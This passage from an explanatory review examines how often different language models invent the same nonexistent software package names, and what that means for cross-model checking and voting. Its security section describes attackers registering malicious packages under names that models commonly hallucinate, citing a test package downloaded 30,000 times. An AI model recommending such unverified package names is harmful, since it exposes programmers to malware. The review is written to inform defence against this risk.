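| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

DeepSeek is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models in the earlier study has disappeared in this group. Small open models can still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters.

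Pairs of the models Churilov tested had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.22 in the names they invented. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, 0.34, with 344 names in common out of the 1,005 that either model invented. The two Claude models had one of the lowest, 0.18, so having the same developer didn't make their inventions more alike.

Of the 2,282 different nonexistent package names in the study, 104 appeared in the output of all five models. These 104 are less than 5% of the names but account for 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). A fake package name in a chatbot's code is therefore much more likely to be one that all five models invented than the count of different names suggests. This doesn't show that a second model would repeat the name if asked the same question, since each model had about 40,000 prompts in which to produce it.

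An earlier version of the study counted 127 shared names, but many of the extra names were not invented. Python code sometimes imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it (programmers install "opencv-python" but write "import cv2"), and 26 of the names came only from correct code of this kind. Some rarer cases may remain in the data.

Comparing Churilov's data with Spracklen and colleagues' does not establish that models have become more alike since 2024. In Churilov's data, 10% of the invented names came from at least four of the five models, while in Spracklen and colleagues' data, 19% came from at least two of the 16 models. But the older open models in Spracklen and colleagues' study produced a huge number of names, many of which probably came up only once. Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, whereas Churilov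 took names only from the code and installation commands. Either difference could have changed the overlap.

### Rust and the trouble with counting names

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied the packages that models recommend for Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Six models made 48,494 recommendations, and 22% didn't match any crate on the researchers' list. Many of the unmatched names were real modules, which are sections within a crate. For example, the models referred to "thread" as a separate crate, but it is part of Rust's standard library.

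Different models produced the same name much more often when the name was a misused real module than when it was made up. Of the misused module names, 55% came from more than one model, and the average Jaccard overlap was 0.44. Of the made-up names, 25% came from more than one model, and the overlap was 0.16.

These figures may be too high. Five of the ten most common "invented" names begin with a stray "t", as in "trefcell" and "thashset", where Rust has types called RefCell and HashSet. That looks like an error in the program that extracted the names. If so, it would have added the same false names to several models' lists and made their inventions look more alike than they are.

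### Why shared names matter for security

An attacker can register a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for people to install it. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado tested this by publishing a harmless package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models had repeatedly invented. People and programs downloaded it 30,000 times in three months. If several models invent the same name, one malicious package can reach the users of all of them.

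Attacks of this kind still seem uncommon. Someone registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also produced at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The risk is somewhat lower in Rust, because a crate mentioned in the code is downloaded only if the programmer also lists it in a separate file.

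### Why some inventions recur

Two models might produce the same name because they learned from the same text, because one learned from the other's output, because their developers post-trained them in similar ways, or because the name is the most plausible wrong answer.

Models don't seem to copy many of their inventions directly from fakes in their training text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that references invented by models rarely shared any parts with fake references already in the scientific literature. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of invented Python package names matched real packages that had since been deleted, though they had expected many to.

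Training text can also lead several models to the same mistake without containing that mistake. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that several models then try to install a package by that name. Models also carry names over from one programming language to another. In a study by Spracklen and colleagues, 8.7% of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

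Zhou and colleagues tested older models to see where the shared imagination came from. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, matched the answer of the model that wrote the question at or just above the 25% rate expected by chance. Newer base models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters did about as well as their post-trained versions. The researchers infer that the effect comes from the pretraining text. That is plausible, but the older models may have been bad at multiple-choice questions in general.

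If the pretraining text is the cause, other models could have written that text, since the web has contained a lot of chatbot output since late 2022. The high overlap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini might have a similar cause, but it could equally come from shared human text or similar naming habits, and Churilov doesn't claim to know which. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the output of different models, then check whether each copy produces the same invented names as the model whose output it was trained on.

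There is less reason to think that post-training determines which names models share. Zhou and colleagues found the effect in base models, so it doesn't depend on post-training. The two Claude models presumably went through fairly similar post-training, yet their inventions overlapped less than those of most other pairs. The experiments with different rewards showed that post-training strongly affects whether a model guesses at all, so it can make inventions more or less common without making them the same.

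Plausibility probably explains many of the shared names. Of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 are one character away from a real package, and these account for 58% of the mentions. Some of these near matches could be coincidence, because the two registries together contain about five million names. In Rust, 86% of the invented names, weighted by how often they came up and excluding misused modules, were within five characters of a real one. The models often left out a hyphen, writing "httpresponse" for "http-response". In Spracklen and colleagues' study, by contrast, most of the invented names came from only one model, and nearly half were at least six characters away from any real package.

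However, what counts as plausible for a model depends on the text it was trained on, so this explanation isn't really an alternative to shared training text. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models on different text and see whether they still invented the same names. Shared data creates the same difficulty in comparisons of architectures.

### Checking one model with another

Agreement between two models can hide an error that they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models both accept the same false claim:

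both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 10% of false claims reduces it to 4.2%.

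Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to estimate whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model is therefore likely to help more than one from a different company.

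Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes they were worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes.

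The majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their agreement was a useful sign, but much less reliable than agreement among nine independent judges, who would almost never all be wrong together. The "right" answers were the majority views of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so the models may do better on plain questions of fact.

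On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen tested 67 models and likewise concluded that combining them rarely beats the best one unless there is a good way to tell which model to trust on each question. But people often don't know in advance which model is best. The nine models in Kohli's study were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the vote beat a model picked at random.

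Voting should work better against made-up names and dates than on these tests, because models usually make up different ones, so no single wrong answer gets many votes. Two models separately giving the same obscure date is better evidence that the date is right than both answering "yes" to a question about it. Voting is riskiest with near misses, such as a package name without its hyphen, because several models may independently produce the same one.

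The format of the question put to the second model also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that models were better at spotting a fictional concept when asked directly whether it was real than when answering a multiple-choice question about it, even when "the concept does not exist" was one of the options. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether Python package names, some real and some invented, were valid. Three of the four detected their own invented names more than 75% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on its own names as on those from other models, so using a different model added little in that case.

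Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller, they have certainly made a shared error. But the check misses any error that both models make consistently, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

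Looking up a package name in the registry is a better check than asking any number of models, but an attacker may have registered the name. A programmer also needs to look at who published the package, how long it has existed and whether it does what the model described.
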